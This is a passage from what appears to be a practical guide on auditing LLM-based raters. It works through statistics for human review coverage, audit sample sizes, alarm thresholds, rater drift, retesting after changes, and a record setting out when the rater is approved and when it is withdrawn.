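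The team should also track how often each reviewer overrides the model. If the model is wrong on 8% of items and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, they should override about 4.8% of scores, or roughly 10 in every 200. A reviewer with that catch rate would override two or fewer scores in 200 only about 0.3% of the time. A rate that low could mean that the reviewer has stopped checking, that the items were unusually easy, or that the model has improved. The planted errors help distinguish between these explanations. The team should also investigate a very high override rate, because the reviewer may be changing correct scores.

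### What partial review leaves behind

Suppose the model rates 10,000 items and is wrong on 8% of them, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the items they check. For the third row, also suppose that half of all the errors are in the tenth of items the model is least confident about.

| Items people review | Errors corrected | Errors left | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 800 | 8% |
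| A random tenth | 48 | 752 | 7.5% |
| The least confident tenth | 240 | 560 | 5.6% |
| All | 480 | 320 | 3.2% |

An organisation that advertises "human review" could be using any of the arrangements in the last three rows. The purpose of reviewing a random tenth of the ratings is to measure how often the model is wrong. It barely improves the data, because no person sees the other nine tenths of the errors.

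Even full review may lower the error rate less than the table shows. If reviewers also change 2% of the correct scores, they introduce 184 new errors, and the final error rate is 5% instead of 3.2%.

Reviewers who miss errors also make the model look more accurate than it is. In the random tenth, they find 48 errors among 1,000 items and report an error rate of 4.8%. Dividing by the catch rate gives the true error rate, 4.8% ÷ 0.6 = 8%, provided that reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones and don't change correct scores. Blind ratings make this correction unnecessary.

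### Auditing over time

An *audit* here means having people rate a random sample of the items the model has already rated, without seeing its scores. Suppose the audit finds no errors in 300 items. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

The team can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. For a sample of *n* items with no errors, this limit is approximately 3 ÷ *n*.

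As with escalation, the overall limit is a poor guide to the error rate on rare items. If the 300 include 15 replies about medicine doses, finding no errors among those is consistent with an error rate as high as 18%. The limit also holds only if the auditors noticed every error. If they catch only 60%, the true rate could be nearly 1.7%. Borderline items still need several raters.

The sample must also include items on which nobody has complained or disagreed. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined cases where models and the original human annotators had given different answers. For GPT-4o, the annotators had been wrong in 13 of 31 cases. The study warns against raising the model's accuracy score accordingly, because nobody had checked the items on which the model and the annotators agreed, and both could have been wrong on some of them.

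A single audit soon goes out of date, so a team needs regular audits and a threshold for action. Suppose the model was wrong on about 5% of items when the team approved it, and the highest acceptable rate is 8%. Each month, people audit 300 items and raise an alarm if they find at least 24 errors. They also pool the last three months and raise an alarm if those 900 items contain at least 59 errors. The table shows how often each alarm would go off.

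| True error rate | One month, 300 items | Three months, 900 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 2% | 2% |
| 7% | 28% | 72% |
| 10% | 90% | over 99% |

A monthly audit detects a sudden failure quickly but is likely to miss a slow decline, which is the reason for pooling. Even if nothing changes, there is nearly a one in five chance of at least one false alarm in a year of 12 monthly audits. The first response to an alarm should therefore be to take a second sample immediately.

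Human raters' standards can also shift. Beck found that annotators became slightly less likely to label statements hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. The effect was small, but over months such a shift could be mistaken for a change in the model. Each audit should therefore include some items that people rated in earlier rounds. If the new human ratings differ noticeably from the old ones, the team needs to retrain its raters or review its rules before concluding that the model has changed.

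### Changes that call for a new test

Audits can detect changes that nobody announced. When a team knows about a change, it should repeat the replacement test and the borderline checks before using the new ratings. The kind of change determines whether the old human ratings are still valid.

| Change | Are the old human ratings still valid? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Yes | Test the new version on the reference sample |
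| New prompt, scale or examples | Yes, unless the team used them to write the prompt | Test again on items kept aside for this purpose |
| New kind of item, language or group of users | No, they don't cover it | Collect human ratings of the new material |
| New policy, such as a stricter definition of "unsafe" | No, they follow the old rules | Have people rate items under the new policy, then test |

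A new version of the system under evaluation belongs in the third row, especially if its developers have used similar judges to improve it, as in Dietz's co-adaptation spiral.

Small prompt changes can have large effects on ratings. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI markers with a marking scheme gave essays an average of 53.6, compared with 66.3 from human markers, who agreed poorly with one another. Adding five example essays from across the range of human marks raised the AI average to 64.0. According to the study, the AI may only have learned the usual range of marks without getting better at telling good essays from weak ones. A retest therefore has to compare ratings item by item, not just the averages.

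Vendors may also update a model without changing its name. To catch this, a team can have the model rate the same 100 items every week and investigate when its answers change more than they normally do between runs.

### The approval record

Before anyone uses the ratings, the team should write down what it has approved and what would end the approval. If it waits until the first bad audit, people who depend on the savings will be tempted to explain the result away. The example below combines figures from the earlier worked examples as if they all described one judge of chatbot replies.

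| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Labelling replies from one named chatbot as safe or unsafe for a monthly report. Not for medicine doses, comparing chatbots or training rewards |
| Rater | Exact model version, prompt and confidence threshold (0.80) |
| Pass marks | At most 5 points worse than a person, both overall and on replies that split people. At most 8% errors among accepted ratings, with 90% confidence |
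| Overall results | 4.5 points worse than a person: pass. Upper bound of 7.6% on errors: pass |
| Borderline results | 15 points worse than a person: fail. Several people rate every reply that the screen marks as possibly borderline |
| Human share | People rate all replies that are below the threshold, possibly borderline or about doses. They also audit 300 accepted ratings a month |
| Owner | One named person with the authority to stop the rater |
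| New test | After any change to the model, prompt, kind of item or policy |
| Withdrawal | If an audit finds 24 errors in 300, people rate another 300 within a week. The owner withdraws the rater if the total reaches 48 in 600 |

In this example, the judge failed on borderline replies, so the team can still use it only for replies on which people are likely to agree, and has to pay for more human raters. If that makes the judge too expensive, the team shouldn't use it.

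The owner shouldn't be someone whose budget depends on keeping the simulated rater. The record should also name the people who will take over if the owner withdraws the rater, and they need to rate regularly enough to stay in practice. After a withdrawal, the ratings it produced since its last satisfactory audit are also in doubt. The team should tell anyone who has used those ratings, and have people re-rate the items behind any decision it can still change.
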